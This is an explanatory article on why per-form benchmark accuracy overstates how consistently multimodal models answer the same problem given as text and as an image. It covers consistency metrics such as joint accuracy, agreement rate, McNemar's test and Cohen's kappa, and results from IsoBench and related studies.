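# Why benchmark accuracy overstates how stable a model's answers are across text and image versions of a problem

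## The same problem as text and as an image

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers usually give the model each problem in one form and report its accuracy, the share it answers correctly. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, and sometimes audio. Such a model may be given the same problem typed, photographed from a page or drawn as a diagram, but its accuracy on typed problems doesn't show how it would do on the other forms. Researchers who study cross-modal consistency give a model one problem in several forms and check whether its answer changes.

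Here is a small problem of the kind this research uses. Each letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 9.

> 2A + B = 15
> A − B = 3
> A + 2B = ?

Adding the first two lines gives 3A = 18, so A is 6, B is 3 and the answer is 12. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 puzzles like this one, with three to five letters each. They gave models every puzzle in three ways: as typed text, as a picture of all the lines, and as a picture of the clues with the last line typed underneath. Each puzzle is one item with three forms, and every form contains everything needed to solve it.

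A model's answer to this item is stable if it gives the same number in all three forms. Three answers of 15 are as stable as three answers of 12, though only 12 is right. A model that answers 12 to the typed puzzle and 15 to the picture has changed its answer to the same problem, but the 15 alone does not show why. The model could have misread the 15 in the first line as 18 and found A = 7 and B = 4, or it could have read every character correctly and then swapped the two values at the end. To separate these cases, van Sprang and colleagues added a fourth prompt that asks the model only to copy out the text in the picture (transcription, or OCR), and they based their main comparison on the items that the model had copied perfectly. Some models also change their answers when given exactly the same input twice (rerun noise), so not every change between forms is due to the form.

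### How text and images enter a model

Text reaches the language model in fewer steps than an image does. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The language model processes these vectors, computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats.

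An image needs more processing than text before it reaches the language model. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the common design. A visual encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 pixels by 16, and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector. A transformer, the kind of neural network that language models also use, then updates each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch with the left half of a "B" can include information from the patch with the right half. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Another trained component, the projector, maps them into the space of the language model's text tokens so that the model can use them. Most current vision-language models follow this order of encoder, projector and language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous visual tokens.

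After the projector, the visual and text tokens form one sequence, and the language model processes them with the same layers, but they represent the problem quite differently. The encoder in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches whether the image contains three short equations or a crowded page, while the typed puzzle needs a few dozen tokens. The typed "15" is one or two exact entries from the vocabulary, but in the image it is a group of dark pixels that may span more than one patch.

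Some models have no visual encoder. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained models that pass raw image patches to the language model through a projection alone. They predict that this design will catch up with the usual one at training budgets well below those of recent flagship models, though it will need a considerably larger budget to catch up at reading text in images. Even without the encoder, the digits in an image still arrive as pixels. Models that accept audio add another input route. In those that Cho and Park (2026) studied in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, separate encoders for sound and images feed one shared language model.

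*VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) presents evidence that the difference in route still matters once everything is inside the same network, at least in the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Shi blocked the answer's access to the evidence layer by layer and found that the answer draws on a picture of text mainly in layers 14 to 30 of 36, and on typed text in nearly the same layers, 12 to 28. Typed text consists of words from the start, but when Shi decoded the intermediate layers as though they were the output, the words in the picture became recognisable only from layer 24. By that measure, the model takes 81% of what it uses from the picture before the characters have turned into words.

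### Three kinds of equivalence

"The same problem in another form" covers at least three different things. One is rendered text, where the experimenter turns typed text into an image without changing the wording, as in the picture of the puzzle above. It is easy to check that the two versions are equivalent, because a perfect transcription of the image reproduces the typed text. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object in *SEAM* that such tests mainly measure symbol recognition. This objection is weaker when a model transcribes an item perfectly but still answers the two versions differently, which is why the transcription check matters so much. The objection does hold in another respect, because an image of a sentence is still a sentence, and a model's success with it is no evidence that the model can work from a diagram.

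Tang and colleagues therefore use paired notations, two established ways of recording the same thing, one in characters and one visual. A chess position can be a board diagram or a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), in which "4k3" describes a row with four empty squares, the black king, and three more empty squares. Chemists write a molecule as a string of letters or draw its structure. A tune can be letters or notes on a staff, and a network can be a table of numbers or dots joined by lines. A solver cannot get from one version to the other by transcription, because neither is a picture of the other. Tang and colleagues convert between them with standard software and require that each version be enough on its own to solve the problem. They concede that absolute equivalence is an ideal, since a drawing always has line styles and positions that the string lacks. The string can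 also contain information that the image lacks. A full FEN line records whose move it is and who may still castle, which a bare board diagram does not show, so a fair pair must supply those facts in both versions or ask questions that do not depend on them.

Rewritten text involves no image. "Twice A plus B makes fifteen" rewrites the first clue, and a French version of the puzzle would be another example. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) distinguishes changes of phrasing, format, context and language, and admits only rewritings that keep the target answer the same. This kind is a useful control for the other two because every version enters the model as text, so the visual encoder can't be the cause if the answer changes. If a model's answers change as much under paraphrase as they do between text and image, the model may have no special trouble with images.

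### What can break equivalence

Comparing a model's answers to the text and image versions of a problem tests consistency only if both versions pose the same problem. The most obvious way they can differ is that one leaves out information. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) compares phone-operating agents that receive the screen as extracted text with agents that also receive a screenshot. The text left out how far the user had read in an e-book, and an agent with text alone could not find the red button that ends a call. Such failures matter to anyone who builds these agents, but they are not inconsistency, because the agent with only text had a harder or even impossible problem.

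Legibility is a matter of degree. Van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that a person could still read their lowest-resolution images, but a model may not be able to read them. Shi rendered the passages that a question depends on as an image and enlarged it in steps. Among questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from typed text, the share whose correct answer appeared in its transcript rose from 49% with characters 9 pixels tall to 86% at 15 pixels. Below 15 pixels, many of the images did not effectively give the model the same problem as the text.

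When the characters were 15 pixels tall, and the transcript contained the answer, the model was right 66.4% of the time from its own transcript and 55.7% of the time from the picture. It had read the text in the picture, so this gap of 10.7 points is inconsistency rather than a failure to read the text. The gap shrank to 3.8 points when the characters were 24 pixels tall. On a smaller set of questions, Shi measured a gap of 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and none for Gemini 4, so the gap is not a fixed property of multimodal models.

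Keeping the instructions identical is harder than it looks, because a prompt that comes with a picture has to mention the picture. In the puzzles of van Sprang and colleagues, the text prompt asks for the result of the final equation, the image prompt tells the model to solve the puzzle in the image, and the mixed prompt tells it to read the image and then solve the equation below. All three ask for step-by-step reasoning and for the answer in the same layout, so the differences are probably harmless. An experiment that asked for reasoning in one form and only the answer in the other would be comparing instructions. Cho and Park, who compare sound with images, keep the question, the answer choices and their order fixed and change only the words that refer to the medium.

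### Accuracy as the margin of a table

Suppose the two forms are equivalent, and a model answers 100 items twice, once as text and once as images. Each item falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

| | Image right | Image wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 60 | 20 | **80** |
| **Text wrong** | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| **Total** | **70** | **30** | **100** |

Accuracy on text is the total of the first row, 60 + 20 = 80, and accuracy on images is the total of the first column, 60 + 10 = 70. Statisticians call such totals marginal because they are written in the margins of the table. Each marginal accuracy counts the items answered correctly in one form and ignores what happened to the same items in the other. A benchmark report of "80% on text, 70% on images" therefore omits the number of discordant items, those right in one form and wrong in the other. In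 this table there are 30. If 70 items were right in both forms, 10 right only as text, none right only as images and 20 wrong in both, both accuracies would be the same, but only 10 items would be discordant.

*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) uses the same layout to compare two models on the same questions, with the rows and columns standing for Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Here, the rows and columns both stand for the same model.

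The table helps separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model is right. Single-form accuracy measures this separately for each form, giving 80% and 70%.

The agreement rate is the share of items that get the same answer in every form, right or wrong. The four cells do not fully determine it. The 60 items in the first cell agree and the 30 discordant items disagree, but the last 10 are wrong in both forms and may have the same wrong answer or two different ones. If 4 of them repeat the same mistake, the agreement rate is 64%. For yes-or-no questions, all 10 would agree because there is only one possible wrong answer. Cho and Park likewise define disagreement as a difference between the two answers, regardless of correctness.

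Joint accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly in every form. In the table it is 60%, lower than either accuracy figure a benchmark would normally report. Coverage, the share answered correctly in at least one form, is 90%. A model that makes the same mistakes in every form can have perfect agreement but poor joint accuracy, so van Sprang and colleagues measure whether answers match across forms separately from whether they are correct in every form.

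In ordinary use, whether a problem reaches a model as text or as an image is mostly an accident. People send a screenshot because it is quicker than copying, or paste text because it was already on the clipboard. In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which users of Microsoft's assistant Copilot had uploaded images. Reading text in the image was among the three most common needs, and the researchers note that some tasks, such as debugging code or translating a short passage, work equally well as text or as a screenshot. In *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of conversations between users and vision-language models, most questions required reading text in an image, and many were homework problems. Often the software determines the form. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's programming interface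 turns a PDF into extracted text plus an image of each page, but takes only the text from a Word file and drops any charts in it. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a similar pairing of text and page images, except that in one of Amazon's interfaces the model gets only text unless the developer has switched citations on. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyses both the text and the visual content of a PDF of up to 100 pages, but only the text of a longer one.

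## What accuracy does and does not imply about consistency

Whether a problem reaches a model as text or as an image is often accidental, so users need a model that answers correctly in both forms. Accuracy in one form sets only a loose upper limit on how often a model can be right in every form.

### Scores that use all of an item's answers

Suppose a model answers N items, each in k forms, with accuracies a₁ to aₖ on the individual forms. Each score below is calculated from an item's k answers taken together. The last column shows the scores for the invented table of 100 items above, where the model gets 80 items right in text, 70 as images and 60 in both forms.

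| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy, J | items right in all k forms ÷ N | 60% |
| Coverage, U | items right in at least one form ÷ N | 90% |
| Agreement rate, A | items with the same answer in all k forms ÷ N | 64% |
| Conditional consistency | J ÷ aⱼ, for a chosen form j | 75% from text, 86% from images |
| J ÷ U | items right in all forms ÷ items right in at least one | 67% |
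| Discordant share, D | U − J | 30% |

Conditional consistency is the chance that a model that solved an item in form j also solves it in every other form. It depends on the starting form, as the two values in the table show. J ÷ U does not depend on a starting form, and it leaves out items that the model never solves. Van Sprang and colleagues defend leaving them out, arguing that failure in every form is inability rather than inconsistency. That is reasonable, but it means that the measure does not penalise a model for giving three different wrong answers to an item.

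With two forms, adding the accuracies counts each jointly solved item twice and each discordant item once, so a₁ + a₂ = J + U. In the example, 80 + 70 = 60 + 90. If a paper reports both accuracies and J, readers can therefore calculate U and D. With three or more forms, the accuracies and J are not enough to determine U and D.

### The same scores under other names

Several papers have introduced these scores under different names. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) tests models on two versions of each question about a photograph and reports "self-consistency" (A) and "comprehensive accuracy" (J) beside ordinary accuracy. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) poses problems in three notations and calls A Consistency@3 and J Invariance@3. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and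 Marasović, 2023) uses plain "consistency" for J. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "consistency" alone whether repeated wrong answers count.

Other names come from running the same task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents and defines pass^k as the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. From n runs, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by average accuracy, which gives conditional consistency over three runs.

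This estimate treats the runs as interchangeable, but forms aren't, because an image may be systematically harder than text. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, borrow the notation for four answer formats, such as multiple choice and true/false, but compute pass^4 directly as the share of items solved in all four. They count a format as solved when the model gets at least two of three paraphrases right, so their J is more lenient than one that requires all twelve answers to be right.

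| Source | Name in the source | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Jimenez and colleagues | self-consistency; comprehensive accuracy | A; J |
| Jawandhia and colleagues | Consistency@3; Invariance@3 | A; J |
| Johnson and Marasović | consistency | J |
| Yao and colleagues | pass^k; pass@k | J; U, over repeated runs |
| Liu and colleagues | pass^4; pass@4; cross-format robustness | J; U; J ÷ U |
| van Sprang and colleagues | Render-Equivalence Rate; Max Modal Coverage; Cross-Modality Failure Rate | A; U; 1 − J ÷ U |

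### How far joint accuracy can fall

An item counts toward J only if the model answers it correctly in every form, so J cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on any one form. J equals that lowest accuracy when the model's errors are nested, meaning that it misses an item in a stronger form only if it also misses that item in the weakest form.

The floor comes from counting errors. In form j the model gets a share 1 − aⱼ of the items wrong. J is lowest when no two forms share an error, because each error then spoils a different item. The spoiled share is then the sum of all the 1 − aⱼ, and what remains is the sum of the accuracies minus (k − 1). If that number is negative, the floor is zero. Altogether:

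> max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves the case k = 2 for a different comparison, between a model and a compressed copy of it. The product of the accuracies, which lies between the floor and the ceiling, is a useful reference value because it is the J to expect if errors in different forms are independent.

| Forms, and accuracy in each | Lowest J | J if errors are independent | Highest J |
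|---|---|---|---|
| 2 forms at 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 forms at 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 3 forms at 95% | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 11 forms at 95% | 45% | 56.9% | 95% |
| 11 forms at 90% | 0% | 31.4% | 90% |

A model that scores 90% in each of three forms can therefore have a joint accuracy, the share of problems it answers correctly in all three, anywhere from 70% to 90%. If its errors in each form are independent, joint accuracy is about 73%. This is close to the minimum when accuracy is high, because rare errors seldom coincide by chance. A model can score 73% without any unusual kind of failure, as long as its errors in one form are largely unrelated to its errors in another.

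Real models can come close to the floor. Jimenez and colleagues include pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a photograph shows any apples and whether there are no apples in it. A model that ignores the word "no" gives the same answer to both questions, so it is right exactly once per pair. Its accuracy is 50% and its J is zero, which is the floor for two questions at 50%. The six models in the study had accuracies of about 50% on these pairs and a J below 17%. Independent guesses would also have given an accuracy of about 50%, but a J of 25%.

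The table also shows why scores over different numbers of forms are not comparable. Adding a form can lower J and A and raise U, but never the reverse. A model with 95% accuracy on every form and independent errors has a J of 86% over three forms and 57% over eleven. This matters for the two benchmarks of van Sprang and colleagues, since REST has three forms and REST+ has eleven (typed text and ten renderings of it). The added forms alone would be expected to cause some drop from REST to REST+. Averaging the two-form scores over all pairs of forms would avoid this problem, but it would not measure whether the model is right on every form.

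### Equal accuracy on different items

Within these bounds, two models with identical accuracies can behave very differently. The two invented models below each score 80% on text and 80% on images over the same 100 items.

| | Right in both | Right only as text | Right only as image | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Model Q** | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A benchmark that reports accuracy separately for each form cannot distinguish P from Q. Text accuracy is J plus the items right only as text, and image accuracy is J plus the items right only as images. Subtracting one from the other cancels J, so the gap is the difference between the items right only as text and those right only as images. This is 0 − 0 for P and 20 − 20 for Q. Both gaps are zero, but switching the form changes whether Q is right on 40 of the 100 items.

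In *The ICL Consistency Test*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) describe the same situation for two wordings of an instruction and point out that it misleads developers. A developer who sees 80% twice will conclude that the model can't solve the other 20% and will try to teach it to. That may be right for P, but Q has solved every item in at least one form and lacks robustness to the change of form. Q would even be the better model for a user who could submit both forms and recognise the correct answer. For a user who submits one form and trusts the result, the two models are equally accurate, but a correct answer from Q is weaker evidence that it will solve the same problem in the other form.

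Researchers often test whether an accuracy gap is larger than chance would produce, and for paired data the standard tool is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which both forms succeed or both fail. If the forms are equally hard, each discordant item is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With T items right only as text and I items right only as images, the test statistic is

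> (T − I)² ÷ (T + I)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. In the earlier table, with 20 and 10 discordant items, the statistic is 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3, so a ten-point gap over 100 items falls just short. With 10 and 0 discordant items the gap is still ten points, but the statistic is 10. (For so few items an exact calculation is better, and it agrees here, since ten coins all land on the same side only 2 times in 1,024.) The accuracies are 80% and 70% in both cases, so accuracies alone are not enough to run the test.

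McNemar's statistic is zero for model Q because neither form is harder for Q. This is not evidence of consistency, because the test cannot detect instability when as many answers change from right to wrong between forms as from wrong to right. It can show that one form is systematically harder, which is how Jawandhia and colleagues use it for their geometry notations.

A retraining experiment by Jimenez and colleagues shows what a single accuracy figure can miss. They added 95,000 questions, built from their own templates, to the training data of the LXMERT model. Its accuracy on the standard benchmark for its original training data hardly moved, from 70.67% to 70.60%, while its J on pairs of rephrased questions rose from 61.9% to 81.5%. The new questions resembled the test, so this does not prove a general improvement, but accuracy on the standard benchmark did not reflect the change. Most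 of the gain in J came from accuracy on the rephrased questions, which rose from 67.8% to 84.0%. Conditional consistency, which partly separates consistency from accuracy, rose from 91% to 97%.

### When accuracy overstates consistency

Whether accuracy overstates consistency depends on which score "consistency" refers to. For joint accuracy the statement has no exceptions in the other direction. Jawandhia and colleagues split accuracy in form j into J and what they call fragile correctness, Fⱼ, the share of items right in that form but wrong in at least one other:

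> aⱼ = J + Fⱼ

Accuracy in form j equals J, the share of items the model solves in every form, plus Fⱼ, the share it solves in form j but fails in at least one other form. Accuracy is therefore never lower than J, and the two are equal only when the model solves every other form of each item it solves in form j.

Agreement behaves differently because it also counts repeated mistakes. Let W be the share of items on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every form. Then A = J + W, and subtracting the two equations gives

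> A − aⱼ = W − Fⱼ

So agreement is higher than accuracy exactly when shared wrong answers outnumber fragile right ones. In the experiments of Jimenez and colleagues, for example, LXMERT had an accuracy of 74.5% on yes-or-no questions before the extra training, with a J of 69.8% and an agreement rate of 89.3%. F therefore averages 4.7 points, and W is 19.5. More recently, GPT-5.2 had an agreement rate of 82% on the geometry problems of Jawandhia and colleagues, with accuracies of 49% to 56%.

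Consistency also doesn't reliably rise with accuracy. Of the six models Jimenez and colleagues tested, LXMERT performed best overall, but ViLBERT answered rephrased questions more consistently, 86.4% against 83.8%. When the researchers obscured irrelevant parts of the photographs, even the most basic model, a small network that started from random weights, was slightly more consistent than LXMERT.

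Some of W may come from the scoring method rather than the model. *MM-R³* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) covered an object in a photograph with different masks and asked what was underneath. People who took this test gave consistent answers 95% of the time, but only 66% of their answers contained the exact word in the reference. Someone who answers "baseball player" three times when the reference is "person" is scored as consistently wrong.

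These identities can also reveal errors in published tables. Since A = J + W, agreement cannot be lower than J. In one experiment, Jawandhia and colleagues had models convert a problem to another notation before solving it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they report a J of 0.918 and an agreement rate of 0.741. These figures cannot both be right under their own definitions. The correctness check may have accepted equivalent expressions such as 6/4 and 3/2, while the count of matching answers treated them as different.

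### Agreement that chance would produce

High accuracy forces a good deal of agreement, even between answers that have nothing to do with each other. Take two independent answerers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on multiple-choice questions with c options. They are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If wrong answers spread evenly over the c − 1 wrong options, two wrong answers match once in c − 1 times. The expected agreement is therefore

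> p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (c − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this baseline to compare different models, but it applies equally to one model answering two versions of a problem. When accuracy is low, observed agreement can be close to the baseline. Llama-3.2-11B scored 28.9% on the text versions of Tang and colleagues' four-option questions and 33.0% on the image versions, which gives an expected agreement of 25.4%. The observed agreement was 28.7%, only 3.3 percentage points higher. Even agreement somewhat above the baseline may be little evidence of consistency, because most questions have one tempting wrong option and so wrong answers are not spread evenly.

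A related score depends only on whether each answer is right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used it in *Beyond accuracy* to test whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. They counted the pictures that both got right or both got wrong. If the two answer independently, the expected share of such pictures is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is the formula above with c = 2. At 95% accuracy each, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5%. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two answerers with this accuracy would still be 90% consistent if they never made a mistake on the same picture.

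The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues called error consistency when they applied it to right and wrong answers in 2020:

> κ = (observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

A κ of 1 means the two sets of errors coincide, 0 means they overlap as much as they would if they were independent, and negative values mean they overlap less than that. For the invented models P and Q, the expected match is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. P matches on every item, so its κ is 1. Q matches on 60%, so its κ is (0.60 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = −0.25. The table with 30 discordant items has a κ of 0.21, and the version with the same accuracies but 10 discordant items has a κ of 0.74.

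Researchers also still use error consistency for its original purpose, comparing models' errors with people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on filled silhouettes of objects and found that 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 made errors that matched people's as closely as people's errors match each other. Ranking the models by κ instead of accuracy reverses the order of 37% of pairs.

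Kappa is unreliable for comparing forms when accuracy is very high, because its denominator is then tiny. If a model makes one error in each form over 100 items, κ is 1 (perfect consistency) when both errors fall on the same item and −0.01 (no consistency beyond chance) when they fall on different items. Geirhos and colleagues advised in 2020 against using kappa near perfect accuracy, and they noted that it corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it. Many current models are near perfect on the easier tests in this field, where the raw number of discordant items is more informative.

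Computing κ on whether answers are right or wrong also treats two different wrong answers as a match, so a model that gives a different wrong answer each time would count as consistent. Weber and colleagues avoid this by computing κ on the predicted labels across 96 prompt setups. They calculate the expected agreement from how often the model uses each label. With this version, a model doesn't score as consistent just by always picking the same label, but the score doesn't reflect which answers are right.

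The independence baseline also assumes that all items are equally hard, which they never are. Suppose a model always solves half the items and has a 60% chance on each of the rest, separately for text and image. Its accuracy is 80% in both forms. Its J is (100% + 36%) ÷ 2 = 68%, above the 64% that independence predicts, and its κ is 0.25. The only link between its text and image answers is that some items are easy for it. Differences in difficulty can have a large effect. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had had the same 61% chance, it would have completed only 2% in all eight. A κ above zero is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two forms alike, but a κ near zero on items of mixed difficulty is a bad sign.

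*HumanVQA* (2026) estimates chance disagreement by simulation instead. For each model, it creates 100 artificial responders with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors, then divides the observed disagreement by the responders' average disagreement. The ratio is close to 1 − κ. Like the formula, the simulation ignores item difficulty, but it could be refined by placing more errors on the harder items.

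### How much consistency is possible at a given accuracy

The ratios J ÷ aⱼ and J ÷ U still depend on accuracy. If a model has accuracy a on both forms and its errors are independent, J ÷ aⱼ equals a, and J ÷ U equals a ÷ (2 − a). J ÷ U is then 33% at 50% accuracy and 82% at 90% accuracy. The Cross-Modality Failure Rate, 1 − J ÷ U, would fall from 67% to 18% even though the errors are independent in both cases. When a more accurate model has a lower failure rate, part of the improvement may therefore come from accuracy alone.

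Johnson and Marasović propose relative consistency to deal with this. They work with contrast sets, in which each question is paired with a slightly altered version that may have a different answer, but the counting is the same for two forms of one item. If a model gets t of the 2n answers to n pairs right, its relative consistency is the fraction of all possible ways to distribute t right answers among the 2n that would give a J no higher than the model's.

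A tiny case shows the calculation. Two items in two forms make four answers, and if two of them are right, there are six ways to place them. In two of the six, both right answers belong to the same item and J is 50%. In the other four, each item has one right answer and J is zero. A model with a J of zero has a relative consistency of 4 ÷ 6 = 67%, and one with a J of 50% has 100%. In general, writing C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j things from n, the number of distributions with exactly j jointly solved items is

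> C(n, j) × C(n − j, t − 2j) × 2ᵗ⁻²ʲ

out of C(2n, t) in all. The first factor chooses the items that are right in both forms. The second chooses the items that get a single right answer, and the third decides in which form each of those is right. Model P, with 160 right answers over 100 items and a J of 80%, has a relative consistency of 100%. For model Q it is about 0.7%.

Relative consistency can rank two models in the opposite order from accuracy, J and J ÷ U. In an example from Johnson and Marasović with 100 pairs, the first model has an accuracy of 65% and a J of 45%, and the second has 75% and 55%. The second also has the higher J ÷ U, at 58% against 53%, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%, against 93.0% for the first. This is because independent errors would give J values of about 42% and 56%, so the first model's J is above its expected value and the second's is slightly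 below. Johnson and Marasović accept that the second model is more useful in practice, but the first model's training method may be better at producing consistent behaviour.

Published results show a similar contrast. A sentence parser and a reading-comprehension model had almost the same J, 17.3% and 17.6%, but their accuracies were 55.3% and 40.1%. If their errors were independent, J would be about 31% for the parser, far above its actual value, and 16% for the reading model, slightly below its actual value. Relative consistency was therefore close to zero for the parser and 97.8% for the reading model.

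Relative consistency shares kappa's assumption that all items are equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, so a high value may reflect only a mixture of easy and hard items. It also behaves like a significance test, because with enough items even a small excess over the expected J pushes it to 100%. On 844 pairs, three training methods with J values of 52.1%, 55.6% and 64.7% all scored 100.0%, so the measure could no longer rank them. Johnson and Marasović mention an alternative, rescaling J between its floor and its ceiling, which would depend less on the number of items. They prefer their own measure because it can be interpreted as a probability.

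### Averaging accuracy and consistency

Leaderboards need one number, and Chou and colleagues obtain theirs from a harmonic mean. Their benchmark rephrases questions, restyles photographs and masks objects. They score correctness by averaging exact matches with a similarity to the reference answer. For consistency they compare a model's responses in pairs, and average the share of pairs above a similarity threshold with the similarity itself. If x is the correctness score and y the consistency score, the overall score is

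> 2xy ÷ (x + y)

The harmonic mean penalizes imbalance between accuracy and agreement more than an ordinary average does. If either is zero, the mean is zero, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores zero. But a model can still raise its score by repeating mistakes. Suppose a model is right in every form on 30% of items and gives a different wrong answer to each form of the rest. Accuracy, agreement and their harmonic mean are all 30%. If the model instead repeats a single wrong answer across all forms of each remaining item, agreement rises to 100% and the harmonic mean to 46%, while accuracy and J stay at 30%.

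In the results on masked objects, two models rank almost equally despite large differences in accuracy and consistency. BLIP-2, an open model, has an overall score of 48.10. Its answers were an exact match for the reference 27.9% of the time, and 82.4% of its responses were consistent across masks. GPT-4o scores 48.57, with 51.7% exact matches and 49.5% consistency. Neither the overall score nor its components give J, so a reader can't tell how often either model named the object correctly under every mask. The two consistency figures also aren't directly comparable, because BLIP-2 always repeated its answer when it received the same input again, while GPT-4o did so only 59.7% of the time.

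## IsoBench, CrossMath and TABVERSE: accuracy reported form by form

Computing joint accuracy requires matching a model's answers to the same item across forms. Many benchmarks pose each item in several forms but report only a separate accuracy for each form. These figures show which forms a model handles badly, but they give only a range for its joint accuracy.

### The text advantage in 2024

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,887 problems in ten tasks, covering mathematical functions, graph algorithms, science questions and chess. Every problem has one image version and at least one text version that should contain the same information. A function appears as a plot, as a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX, or as computer code. A graph (a network of points joined by lines) appears as a drawing, as a matrix showing which points are connected, or as a story, such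 as one about driving between cities. For the science questions, one of the researchers wrote the description of each figure by hand, because GPT-4's descriptions often included reasoning that made the question easier.

The models are from early 2024 and long superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Averaged over the four subjects, GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.2% on images and 68.9% on text, Gemini 1.0 Pro 40.7% and 55.6%, and Claude 3 Opus 43.3% and 72.0%. These averages contain two small errors. The science text score covers only physics, while the image score also includes chemistry, and Claude's four text scores average about 70.5%, not 72.0%. With both corrected, the models still score about 20, 17 and 27 points higher on text.

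The averages hide large differences between the text forms, as three of the tasks show.

| Task | Form | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a function's breakpoints | Plot | 5.9% | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| | Formula | 86.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| | Code | 96.1% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Are two points connected? | Drawing | 75.8% | 50.8% | 53.1% |
| | Matrix | 80.5% | 50.0% | 82.0% |
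| | Story | 95.1% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| Who won the chess game? | Board | 54.3% | 45.7% | 41.5% |
| | Algebraic layout | 50.4% | 27.5% | 60.1% |
| | Move list (PGN) | 85.7% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| | Position string (FEN) | 50.4% | 8.1% | 74.4% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini did better with text than with the picture only when the text was a move list. This may be because the move list isn't equivalent to the other forms. Fu and colleagues call two forms isomorphic if each can be converted into the other without loss. But many different games lead to the same final position, so the moves can't be recovered from the board. Players also often resign before checkmate, so the final position may not show who won.

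The matrix and the story are closer to equivalent, since both record which points are connected, but all three models still scored 12 to 25 points higher with the story. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models did better with text formats that are common in their training data. Formulas, code, matrices and prose are therefore separate forms, and a single score for "text" depends on which of them the researchers chose.

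Images did not always lower accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a function was convex or concave 74.8% of the time from a plot, against 66% when given the formula or the code. Some of the gap in the other tasks may come from how the models answered. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every form, but the replies to images were often cursory and sometimes gave an answer without any reasoning.

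### Giving a model both forms, or translating one into the other

Fu and colleagues tried two remedies. IsoCombination puts all the forms of a problem into one prompt. IsoScratchPad starts from the image alone. The model first describes the image in text, then solves the problem from that description without seeing the image again. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Task | Image | Best text form | IsoCombination | IsoScratchPad |
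|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow through a network | 36.7% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Connectivity | 75.8% | 95.1% | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| Physics | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Chemistry | 69.3% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 88.0% |

The gain of 9 points on maximum flow may come from the second text form rather than the image, because the combined prompt for a graph contains the matrix and the story as well as the drawing. The science questions are a better test of adding an image because they have only one text form. On those questions, adding the image to the text changed each of the three models' scores by only one or two questions out of 75, and in chemistry all three scores fell.

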